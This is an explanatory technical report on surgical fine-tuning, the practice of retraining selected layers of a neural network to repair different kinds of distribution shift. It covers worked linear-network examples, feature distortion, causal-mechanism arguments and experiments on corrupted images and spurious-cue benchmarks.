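# Which Network Layers Must Change to Repair Different Kinds of Distribution Shift

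## What it means to repair part of a network

Surgical fine-tuning repairs a trained neural network by retraining a few of its layers on a small amount of new data and leaving the rest unchanged. Engineers use it when the data a network must handle differ from its training data, a difference called a distribution shift. The usual choices had been to retrain the whole network or only its final layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of shift. Retraining the early layers worked best for corrupted images, the middle layers for unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layers for altered labels. Work from 2025 and 2026 has found limits to this rule.

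### Layers, representations and the head

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each class. It is a chain of functions, written f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, that applies f₁ to the image, f₂ to the result, and so on up to fₙ. Each fᵢ is a layer with its own parameters θᵢ, the adjustable numbers that determine what the layer computes. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters and then applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The vector a layer outputs for an image is that layer's representation of the image.

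The last layer, or head, is linear. It takes the output of the layer before it, the penultimate representation z, and computes a score for each class c as a weighted sum, w_c · z + b_c. The network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, z has 2,048 entries, so a head that separates two classes has 4,098 of the network's more than 23 million parameters. Researchers usually group consecutive layers into blocks and treat each block as a unit.

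Training starts from random parameters. A program measures the loss, which is how far the network's scores on labelled examples fall from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction each parameter must move to lower the loss, and takes a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a trained network and usually uses far fewer examples. Freezing a layer means leaving its parameters out of the updates.

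Freezing a layer fixes the function it computes, but its outputs can still change. If an engineer tunes f₁ and freezes everything after it, all the later representations change because every frozen layer receives a different input. Tuning only the head leaves z unchanged for every image, so the new head can only reweight what z already contains.

*Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026) describes practitioners' common assumption that early layers hold generic features useful for many tasks and later layers hold features specific to one task. The standard advice to freeze the early layers and tune the last ones follows from that assumption. This advice makes sense when the task has changed and the images look much as before, but less sense when the task is the same and the images have become blurry.

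### Where a shift sits

Here p(x, y) is the probability that an image x and a label y occur together in the source data, on which the network trained, and q(x, y) is the same probability in the target data, which come from the new conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between p and q. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, shows why some limit on this difference is necessary when the target data are unlabelled. If every "cat" became a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat" while the images stayed the same, no number of unlabelled images would reveal the change. A few labelled target examples would reveal it, and Lee and colleagues assume in their main experiments that such examples are available.

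Lee and colleagues sort shifts by the level of processing at which the change occurs. In an input-level shift, the low-level appearance of the images changes but their content stays the same, as when a traffic camera's lens clouds over and blurs its images of cars. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, a supermarket scale trained to recognize vegetables from carrots and cabbages might be used on okra. In an output-level shift, the images and their features stay the same but the mapping from features to labels changes, as when a drink-labeling machine is moved from a part of the United States where people say "soda" to one where they say "pop".

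This sorting draws on the principle of independent causal mechanisms from causal theory, which holds that the process that generates data consists of separate modules that do not influence one another. A shift would then correspond to a change in one module, and the repair could also be confined to one part of the network. Lee and colleagues offer this as an intuition. They assign shifts to their three levels by judgement and give no test for determining the level of a shift in a new data set.

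Statisticians classify these shifts differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the standard types, including covariate shift, in which p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). The inputs change, but the rule for labelling them does not. Blurred cars and unfamiliar vegetables both fit this definition, so the term doesn't distinguish input-level shifts from feature-level ones, although according to Lee and colleagues the two call for repairs in different parts of the network.

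"Label shift" is a more likely source of confusion. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the term in its usual statistical sense, where p(y), the frequency of each label, changes while p(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays fixed. Their motivating case is diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes one diagnosis more common without changing its symptoms. Lee and colleagues also use "label shift" in passing for their output-level cases, but they mean something else. In their plainest example, CIFAR-Flip, they take CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes numbered 0 to 9, and replace every label y with 9 − y. Because CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, the class frequencies stay the same. The change is in which label goes with a given picture, and the textbook name for that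 is concept shift.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two of the output-level data sets involve a spurious cue, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the first, Waterbirds, to study classifiers that rely on a photograph's background. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is the spurious cue, and the bird is the core feature, the property that predicts the label in every setting of interest.

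Label and background together make four groups, and their sizes are very uneven. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attach the same four numbers to the groups in another order, with landbirds on water as the group of 56. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the data set, state that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

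CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, made without pasting images together. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Average accuracy hides failures on such data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and cue. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, its average accuracy on the Waterbirds test images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds average can stay high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it.

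In their repair experiments, Lee and colleagues use the training set as source data and a set with equally many images from each group as target data. The distribution of images within each group stays the same, but the groups' proportions change. Waterbirds on land go from 1.2% of the data to 25%, and waterbirds overall go from 23% to 50%, so the shift changes class frequencies as well as breaking the link between bird and background. Calling this an output-level shift depends on an empirical claim, defended by Kirichenko and colleagues, that a network trained on such data usually learns the core feature well but its head gives too much weight to the spurious cue. Where this claim is false, a new head cannot repair the network.

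Researchers check such claims with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation to see what can be read from it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced these probes and found that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. On Waterbirds, one would run each image through the trained network, record z, and fit one linear classifier to predict the bird type and another to predict the background. If both do well, z carries both kinds of information in a form that a linear head can use, but this doesn't show whether the network's existing head uses it. Training a probe on z to predict the task label is the same computation as last-layer retraining, done for a different purpose.

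Waterbirds and CelebA remain standard data sets, with some reservations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that on both, ordinary training leaves a large gap between groups and different repair methods get different scores, as they should on such a benchmark. But the methods' scores on the two data sets correlate only mildly, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence about CelebA, let alone about a new problem. Waterbirds also contains labelling mistakes, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a corrected version.

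### Surgical fine-tuning, defined

Let L(θ₁, …, θₙ) be the average loss on the labelled target examples, and let S be a set of layers. Surgical fine-tuning on S means:

minimise L(θ₁, …, θₙ) over the θᵢ with i in S, and hold every other θᵢ at its pretrained value.

The formula includes familiar methods as special cases: S = {1, …, n} is full fine-tuning, S = {n} changes only the head, and S = {n−k, …, n} is the common practice of tuning the last few layers. Lee and colleagues added the case where S is near the input. For S = {1}, the repaired network is fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁′, where f₁′ is a new first layer and the other layers are unchanged.

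Full fine-tuning can reach any solution that a smaller S can reach, so with unlimited target data it should do at least as well. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that freezing helps because target data are scarce, and tuning more parameters than the shift requires can overfit the few examples and damage what the network had already learned correctly.

### The design of the 2022 experiments

In all their supervised experiments, Lee and colleagues first trained a network on the source data. Starting from that network each time, they tuned each block on a small labelled target set with all other blocks frozen. For comparison, they also tuned the whole network on the same examples. For every variant they tried several learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and used held-out target data to choose the rate and decide when to stop training. They ran everything with three random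 seeds and measured accuracy on a separate set of target images. Their main measure is the accuracy after tuning one block minus the accuracy after tuning the whole network.

Lee and colleagues used three networks. ResNet-26, which they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, has three blocks of convolutional layers and a head. ResNet-50 has four such blocks and a head, and was trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, before it was trained on the source data. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention layers, and was first trained on images with accompanying text. In the vision transformer, they tuned the patch-embedding layer, the first three attention blocks, the last three, or the head.

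| Data set | What differs in the target data | Level of shift | Network | Labelled target images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Severe corruption (noise, blur, frost and others) | Input | ResNet-26 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-C | Severe corruption, 1,000 classes | Input | ResNet-50 | 5,000 |
| Living-17 | New subtypes within 17 animal classes | Feature | ResNet-50 | 850 |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes within 30 classes | Feature | ResNet-50 | 1,500 |
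| CIFAR-Flip | Label y becomes 9 − y | Output | ResNet-26 | not listed |
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background unlinked | Output | ResNet-50 | 400 |
| CelebA | Hair colour and gender unlinked | Output | ResNet-50 | 400 |
| Camelyon17 | Medical images from a different hospital | Natural, closest to input | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 100 |
| FMoW | Satellite images of Africa | Natural, closest to feature | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 62 |

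The method needs more labels than the size of its tuning sets suggests, because the held-out target images are labelled too. For Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues used another hundred images to choose the settings. Comparing the best of several blocks with a single run of full fine-tuning favours the blocks, because they get more chances to come out ahead by luck. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues used held-out target data to choose the block, and the chosen block performed about as well as the best one.

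The paper labels its Waterbirds and CelebA results as average accuracy on the target data, but they are much more plausible as worst-group accuracies. Before any repair, the networks score only 31.7% on Waterbirds and 27.8% on CelebA, while a classifier that used only the background would still get half of a balanced Waterbirds set right.

The procedure is also limited because it tries only a few of the sets S that the formula allows. A ResNet-50 with four blocks and a head has 31 non-empty sets, and the procedure covers six: each unit alone, and all five together. A pair of distant blocks might do better than any single block, but the procedure would not show this. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) studied a smaller question, how to remove a trained classifier's remaining errors, and compared all 35 ways of choosing three layer groups out of seven. It concluded that claims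 about which layers to repair need a baseline of this kind.

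## Constructed cases where the faulty layer is known

With real data, nobody knows which layer a shift has made wrong, so researchers can't check whether an experiment has found the right block to change. Lee and colleagues therefore also built cases in which they introduced the fault themselves. Some are networks small enough to solve with algebra, and one is a trained image classifier that they damaged one block at a time.

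### A new first layer or a new head

The algebra concerns a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), whose input x is a list of d numbers. The first layer multiplies x by B, a table of parameters with k rows. The ReLU function φ then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, and the head v takes a weighted sum of the k entries. The output is one number instead of a score for each class, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the label. Lee and colleagues assume that training on the source data went perfectly, so the pretrained layers, B₀ and v₀, give the right output for every source input.

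Their Proposition 1 covers corrupted inputs, where each source input x becomes Ax in the target and the label stays the same. A can be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. Replacing B₀ with B₀A⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because B₀A⁻¹Ax = B₀x and the head receives the same input as before.

Retraining only the head can fail. Let A = −I, which reverses the sign of every input, and suppose that B₀x has only positive entries on the source data. On the target data all those entries are negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the output is zero for any head v. For example, with B₀ = 1, v₀ = 1 and a source input of 2, the output is 2. The corrupted input is −2, so ReLU gives 0 and no v can restore the output to 2. Changing B to −1 does.

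Proposition 2 covers changed labels. The inputs stay as they were, and every label y becomes ty for some number t. The head tv₀ repairs this exactly, for every t. Here it is a new first layer that can fail. Take t = −1 and suppose that all the source labels and all the weights in v₀ are positive. Whatever B is, φ outputs no negative numbers, so the network's output cannot fall below zero, while every target label does. (The main text of the paper prints this last claim with "= 0", but the appendix, which has the proof, has "> 0". The appendix is right.)

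Each proposition shows that tuning the right layer can repair every shift of the given form, but that tuning the wrong layer fails on certain chosen shifts. The propositions don't establish how often the wrong layer fails, and it sometimes works. If A = 2I, so that every pixel value doubles, halving the head's weights v works as well as halving B, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). If t = 2, doubling B works as well as doubling v. The first layer can also repair t = −1 when the head's weights are 1 and −1, since swapping the two rows of B reverses the sign of the output.

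The match with real corruptions is also partial. Lee and colleagues say that an invertible A can describe corruptions such as Gaussian blur and brightness shifts. They note that pixelation is a matrix without an inverse, and no first layer can restore the detail it removes. Four of the fourteen corruptions in their CIFAR-10-C experiments are random noise, which differs from image to image and so matches no single A.

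Both propositions compare the best parameters each layer could have, as if target data were unlimited. They cannot explain why full fine-tuning would do worse, because that explanation has to involve scarce data.

### Why full fine-tuning can do worse

The effect appears even in a linear network (without ReLU) that has three inputs and a single-number representation (k = 1). Here v is one number, b is a list of three, and the output is v(b·x). The true rule is w = (1, 1, 1), so the right label is the sum of the three inputs. In the source data, the third input is always zero. The pretrained network has v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0), so it is right on all the source data and wrong whenever the third input is not zero.

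The target data contain inputs with a non-zero third entry. The only two labelled examples to tune on are e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1), both labelled 1. Neither involves the second input, which the network already handles correctly.

If only the first layer is trained, the loss is (b₁ − 1)² + (b₃ − 1)². b₁ is already 1, and b₃ rises from 0 to 1. b₂ does not appear in the loss, so it stays at 1. Training ends at b = (1, 1, 1), which is correct for every possible input.

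If both layers are free, the loss is (vb₁ − 1)² + (vb₃ − 1)². With errors r₁ = vb₁ − 1 and r₃ = vb₃ − 1 and very small training steps, v changes at the rate −2(r₁b₁ + r₃b₃), b₁ at the rate −2r₁v and b₃ at the rate −2r₃v. Multiplying each rate by its own parameter gives the same total for the head as for the first layer, so v² and |b|² (the sum of the squares of b's entries) grow or shrink by equal amounts. Their difference, v² − |b|², therefore stays at its starting value of 1 − 2 = −1.

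At the end of training the network fits both examples, so b₁ = b₃ = 1/v, while b₂ is still 1. The conserved difference gives v² − (2/v² + 1) = −1, so v⁴ = 2 and v ≈ 1.19. On the unseen input e₂ = (0, 1, 0), the network now predicts vb₂ ≈ 1.19, whereas the pretrained network correctly output 1. The head v grew because a larger v helps raise vb₃. Training on e₁ shrank b₁ to compensate, but no example did the same for b₂.

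| Layers tuned on e₁ and e₃ | v | b | Output on e₁ | Output on e₂ (unseen) | Output on e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First layer only | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.19 | (0.84, 1, 0.84) | 1 | 1.19 | 1 |

Tuning the head alone does not help here, because the representation of e₃ is zero, so no v can raise the output. Full fine-tuning no longer fails once there is enough data. With e₂ as a third labelled example, it gets all three inputs right.

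Lee and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 1. The source inputs fill a subspace with d_src dimensions, and the new inputs fill a subspace with d_orth dimensions at right angles to it. Half of the target data comes from each, and the rule that produces the labels is the same throughout. The number of target examples, n, must exceed 10·d_orth·log(2/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure, and must be smaller than d_src. For one new direction and δ = 0.05, 37 examples are enough, provided that the source inputs have at least 38 dimensions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, first-layer tuning ends with zero loss on the whole target distribution, while full fine-tuning has a positive loss at every moment of training. Stopping early does not help. (The worked example has two examples and a two-dimensional source, so it does not satisfy n < d_src. That condition only guarantees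 that some source direction is missing from the target examples, and in the worked example e₂ is missing by choice.)

The proof for first-layer tuning follows the example. With v fixed, fitting B is ordinary least squares, so training reaches zero loss on the tuning examples. There are enough examples to cover all the new directions. The first layer does not change in any source direction the examples miss, but it was already correct in those directions.

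The proof that full fine-tuning fails is by contradiction. Suppose the loss reached zero at some moment. In a missed source direction, the first layer's output has not changed, so the head v must still have its pretrained value, or the prediction there would be wrong. But if v is unchanged, so is |b|². The part of b in the source directions must also be unchanged, so the part in the new directions must have its original length. Random initialization before pretraining set that length, because the source data has no component in those directions. The true rule requires one specific length, and the probability that a random length equals it is zero.

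The theorem proves only that some network, some pair of distributions and some n behave this way. It requires a linear network and, for the failure of full fine-tuning, a representation with one entry, where any change to the head rescales the output in every direction at once. The head of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 entries as input. Theorem 1 also concerns new inputs, which are a different kind of shift from the corruption in Proposition 1, so it doesn't imply that first-layer tuning beats full fine-tuning on blurred images.

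The theorem also does not bound the size of the loss, which in the example depends on the relative scale of the first layer and the head. That scale cannot be determined from the pretrained network's outputs. The networks with v = 2, b = (½, ½, 0) and with v = ½, b = (2, 2, 0) both compute the same function as the original, but after full fine-tuning on the same two examples, the conserved difference gives a prediction on e₂ of 1.03 for the first and 1.38 for the second. The head moves less when the first layer is smaller relative to it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. It derives the error after fine-tuning exactly and finds that a smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets a network both reuse and refine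 its features. It also finds that the initial scales affect fine-tuning in ResNets and small transformers.

Freezing the head is the extreme case of slowing it down. If the head in the example learns at a tenth of the first layer's rate, the conserved quantity becomes v² − |b|²/10 and the prediction on e₂ ends at 1.04 instead of 1.19. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that do have ReLU and whose two layers train at different rates. In its analysis, the difference in rates allows the network to learn a new feature and keep the old ones. Freezing is therefore one way to protect the pretrained features, and perhaps not the best one.

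### Feature distortion

The example depends on two facts. The first layer does not change in directions absent from the tuning data, and the head and the first layer can only change together. Lee and colleagues took both from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), in which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues used them to compare full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining. Fine-tuning changes the representations of inputs that resemble the tuning data but not those of other inputs, and a single head then has to serve both. Kumar's group call this feature distortion.

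The two groups place the fault in different layers. Kumar and colleagues start with a good first layer and a head with random or zero weights, as is usual when an engineer adapts a pretrained network to a new task. The head has to change a lot to become correct, and the first layer has to change with it. Their main theorem, which does not require a one-entry representation, gives a lower bound on the error outside the span of the tuning data throughout training. The bound grows with the distance between the starting head and the correct one, and is zero when the head starts out correct. In Lee and colleagues' setting, the head starts out correct and the first layer is incomplete. Their Theorem 1 therefore uses Kumar and colleagues' lemmas but does not follow from the main theorem.

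Because of this difference, the remedy Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to retrain the head with everything else frozen and then fine-tune the whole network, changes nothing in the worked example. The best head for e₁ and e₃ on the old representation is v = 1, which is already its value, so full fine-tuning follows the same path to 1.19. Together, though, the two papers support a common rule for linear networks with little or unrepresentative data, which is to freeze whatever is already right. Kumar and colleagues prove the mirror image of Theorem 1, that as the pretrained first layer approaches the ideal one, the error of last-layer retraining on distant inputs becomes negligible next to that of full fine-tuning.

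They also tested the idea on real networks. Unlike the other experiments in this report, these measured accuracy on a data set that the tuning never used, for example tuning on black bears and sloth bears and testing on brown bears and polar bears. Across ten such test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3%, last-layer retraining 66.2%, and the two-step method 68.9%. On new images from the tuning distribution, full fine-tuning was ahead of last-layer retraining, 85.1% to 82.9%. The tuning sets had from about 20,000 to over a million images, so a shortage of examples does not fully explain full fine-tuning's lower accuracy on the ten test sets. The tuning data did not cover the test conditions.

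The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On the animal data set Living-17, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's penultimate representation moved during full fine-tuning. The average was 0.0188 for images like those in the tuning set and 0.0167 for the others. The difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the margin of error, but in the linear theory the representations of sufficiently different inputs would not move at all, and here they moved almost as much. The two-step method moved both by about a twentieth as much. Their other predictions held up better. When they stopped full fine-tuning at its best accuracy on the test distribution, it still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for last-layer retraining. When they started from a poorer pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better on the unfamiliar Living-17 animals, 71% to 66%, as expected if freezing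 helps only when the frozen part is good.

### Noise in one block

In a test closer to practice, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of one block, or of the head, in a ResNet-26 they had trained on CIFAR-10. They then tuned each block separately, and also the whole network, on images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The images and labels did not change. This simulated a shift whose repair lies in a known block. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

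| Block tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the noisy block restored accuracy to about 92% in all four cases. Tuning a different block sometimes gave much lower accuracy, between 27% and 35% for the worst mismatches. When the noise was in the first block, accuracy fell as the tuned block got further away, from 68.8% to 48.0% to 33.7%.

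Lee and colleagues conclude that tuning the responsible block beats tuning any other block or the whole network, but their figures support a narrower claim. Full fine-tuning trailed the best single block by 4.7 points when the noise was in the first block, but came within 0.7 points of it in the other three cases. On this evidence, an engineer who cannot locate the fault risks little by tuning everything, unless the fault is near the input.

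The exception to the diagonal is in the last column. When the noise was in the head, tuning the third block gave 92.0% and tuning the head gave 91.8%, a difference well inside the margin of error. A noisy head is still a linear map from the penultimate representation z to ten scores. If its ten weight vectors still point in independent directions, the block before it can in principle adjust z until the scores are right. So a successful repair in the third block doesn't prove that the third block was at fault. In the reverse case, with the noise in the third block, a new head reached only 62.0%.

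The experiment also guarantees that a local repair exists, because restoring the block's original parameters would fix the network. For blurred photographs, a local repair may not exist. The table is good evidence that tuning the right block works when the fault is local, but it doesn't show whether real shifts are local. Lee and colleagues used the same noisy networks to test a method of choosing layers automatically, which a later section covers.

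### The causal argument

Lee and colleagues expect real shifts to be local because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues explain the principle with weather stations in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Altitude A affects temperature T, so the joint distribution splits into P(A), the distribution of station altitudes in a country, and P(T | A), which reflects the physics that makes high places cold. P(A) differs between Austria and Switzerland, but P(T | A) is nearly the same. If the joint distribution is instead split into P(T) and P(A | T), neither part is stable. From the principle, Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a small change in a distribution usually alters only a few of its causal factors.

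Lee and colleagues extend this to networks by treating a classifier as the inverse of the process that produces images from labels. Suppose the image is g₂(g₁(y)), where g₁ turns a label y into an object and g₂ turns the object into pixels. If both steps are reversible, the classifier can invert g₂ in its first layer and then invert g₁. A change in g₂, such as a new lens, then requires changing only the first layer. Proposition 1 is the simplest case of this argument, with A playing the role of the lens.

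One condition of the argument is that each step is reversible by itself, with no information lost. If information is lost, the best guess about the cause depends on every factor at once. In the weather station example, suppose someone has to infer altitude A from temperature T. In a country with more high stations, the same temperature points to a somewhat greater altitude, although the physics is identical. Only P(A) has changed, but the whole inference from T to A changes with it. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that in a non-causal factorization, one changed mechanism will affect many of the terms, if not all. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model needs only partial adaptation after a shift, but a non-causal one needs fine-tuning as a whole. An image classifier infers cause from effect, so a strict reading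 of the causal literature recommends full fine-tuning for it.

The other condition is that the layers undo the steps one at a time and in order. Training does not enforce this. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, studied this in networks that generate images, which run in the causal direction. For two layers f₁ and f₂ and an invertible operation ω, the pair ω⁻¹ ∘ f₁ and f₂ ∘ ω computes the same overall function, so data alone are not enough to determine which layer an operation belongs to. Training can also blur an existing division between layers. In the simplest case, two numbers a and b must multiply to a target c, and training on random samples drifts towards a = b = √c, whatever the true a and b were.

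Besserve and colleagues' experiments on face generators gave mixed results. They stretched the internal maps of one layer by half. At an intermediate layer, this moved the eyes apart but mostly kept their size, as it would if the layer handled the spacing of facial features. At a finer layer, the stretched faces had artefacts, which got worse after another 40,000 training steps. The group then computed a statistic that is close to 1 when successive layers are independent in the required sense. The values clustered near 1 in the decoder, the half of the network that turns a code into an image. They were spread much more widely in the encoder, which turns an image into a code, especially in the layers that handle fine detail.

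A classifier computes in the same direction as the encoder, so the finding counts against the assumption that the argument of Lee and colleagues depends on most. The departure from that assumption is greatest near the pixels, where they argue the network should change to repair blur and noise. The finding does not refute their argument, because the encoder was trained without labels and the statistic captures only one aspect of independence between convolutional filters.

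Even when a trained network has separable parts, they need not be blocks of consecutive layers. *Position* (2026), which argues for building generative models of network parameters, reviews evidence that networks decompose into reusable sub-circuits, but notes that the boundaries of these modules are not local in the raw parameters. The kind of shift may not determine which layer is at fault either. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) fitted linear probes to successive layers of a ResNet-18 and compared results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to images in a hundred classes. For a given corruption, the layer with the best probe on one data set was often not the best on the other. Probing a layer is different from retraining it, but if the corruption alone determined where a network goes wrong, the same layer should have been best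 on both data sets more often.

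## Corrupted images: changing the first layers

The clearest input-level shifts are image corruptions such as blur, frost and sensor noise. Lee and colleagues tested 14 corruptions on CIFAR-10 images and 15 on ImageNet images, all at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

| What training may change | CIFAR-10-C (1,000 labelled target images) | ImageNet-C (5,000 labelled target images) |
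|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| All layers | 79.9 (0.7) | 50.7 (0.1) |
| The best single block | 82.8 (0.6) | 51.6 (0.1) |
| All layers, with a penalty on parameter changes | 81.7 (0.6) | 48.8 (0.3) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, first to last | 80.5 (0.7) | 50.7 (0.1) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, last to first | 78.8 (0.8) | 49.8 (0.2) |

They picked the best block on held-out target images, and it was the first block on both data sets.

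On CIFAR-10-C, tuning only the first block beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 points of accuracy. On ImageNet-C the margin was 0.9 points. The standard errors are small enough that chance differences between runs don't explain it, but finding the best block takes five tuning runs (four blocks and the head) instead of one. Most of the improvement over the untuned network comes from having labelled corrupted images at all, since full fine-tuning achieves 90% of the best block's gain on CIFAR-10-C and 97% on ImageNet-C.

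Some of the remaining gain on CIFAR-10-C may depend little on which layers change. A penalty that discourages changes anywhere in the network recovered 1.8 of the 2.9 points, though it hurt performance on ImageNet-C. The unfreezing results are better evidence for changing the first layers, because the two schedules differ only in the order in which they unfreeze layers. Starting with the first layers beat starting with the last by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 on ImageNet-C.

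### Why an early layer can undo blur or noise

The first convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the one to its right. Where a dark region (value 0) has a bright region (value 1) to its right, the filter outputs 1 at the boundary, and later layers use that output to detect an edge.

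Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel. The filter's output at the edge still averages 1, but its standard deviation is now 0.71, and the noise creates false edges of similar size in flat regions. A wider filter, which subtracts the average of three pixels on the left from the average of three on the right, also averages 1 at the edge, but with a standard deviation of only 0.41.

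Blur requires a different change. If each pixel becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 turns into 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1. The old filter now gives at most ⅓. A filter that subtracts the second value from the fifth gives 1 again.

In both cases the layers above receive roughly the same signal as before the corruption, so they can still combine edges into a wing and count a wing as evidence for "bird". The repair also changes few parameters. If the first layer stayed as it was, every later computation that uses edges would have to adjust to the distorted signal. When a matrix can undo the corruption, the repair restores the signal exactly, as shown in the previous section. Random noise has no inverse, so the wider filter only averages it out and loses some fine detail.

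### More target data, less advantage

Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C experiment with target sets of different sizes. Tuning the early layers helped even with one labelled image per class, or ten images in all. As the target set grew, the gap between tuning only the first block and fine-tuning the whole network narrowed. This fits their view that freezing layers helps because target data are scarce.

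The size of the target set may also partly explain the small margin on ImageNet-C. That set has only five images per class, but all classes share edges and textures, so the first block can learn from all 5,000 images. This explanation remains a guess, because the two experiments also used different networks and Lee and colleagues did not vary the number of ImageNet-C images.

### Adapting without labels

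A traffic camera whose lens clouds over supplies plenty of blurred images and nobody to label them. Test-time adaptation is the attempt to adjust a network during use, from the unlabelled images it has to classify. To see whether freezing helps here too, Lee and colleagues used MEMO, a method from 2021 that works on one image at a time:

1. Make 32 altered copies of the image with standard augmentations, the random changes that engineers use to vary training images.
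2. Run the copies through the network and average the 32 lists of class probabilities into one list, p̄.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, H = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c, where the sum runs over the classes c.
4. Change the parameters by one or two gradient steps that lower H, then classify the original image.

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. Suppose there are two classes and two copies, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. If the network gave the first class 0.9 on both copies, the entropy would be 0.33. Lowering H therefore pushes the network to classify all the copies alike and confidently.

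The episodic form resets the parameters to their pretrained values after each image. Lee and colleagues added an online form, in which the changes accumulate across images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over ten corruptions of CIFAR-10 and fourteen of ImageNet.

| Layers that MEMO may change | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
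| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block | not tested alone | not tested alone | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

(The untuned accuracies are higher than in the labelled experiments because the corruptions differ and, for ImageNet-C, so does the network, here a small vision transformer that Lee and colleagues ran on 2,000 test images.)

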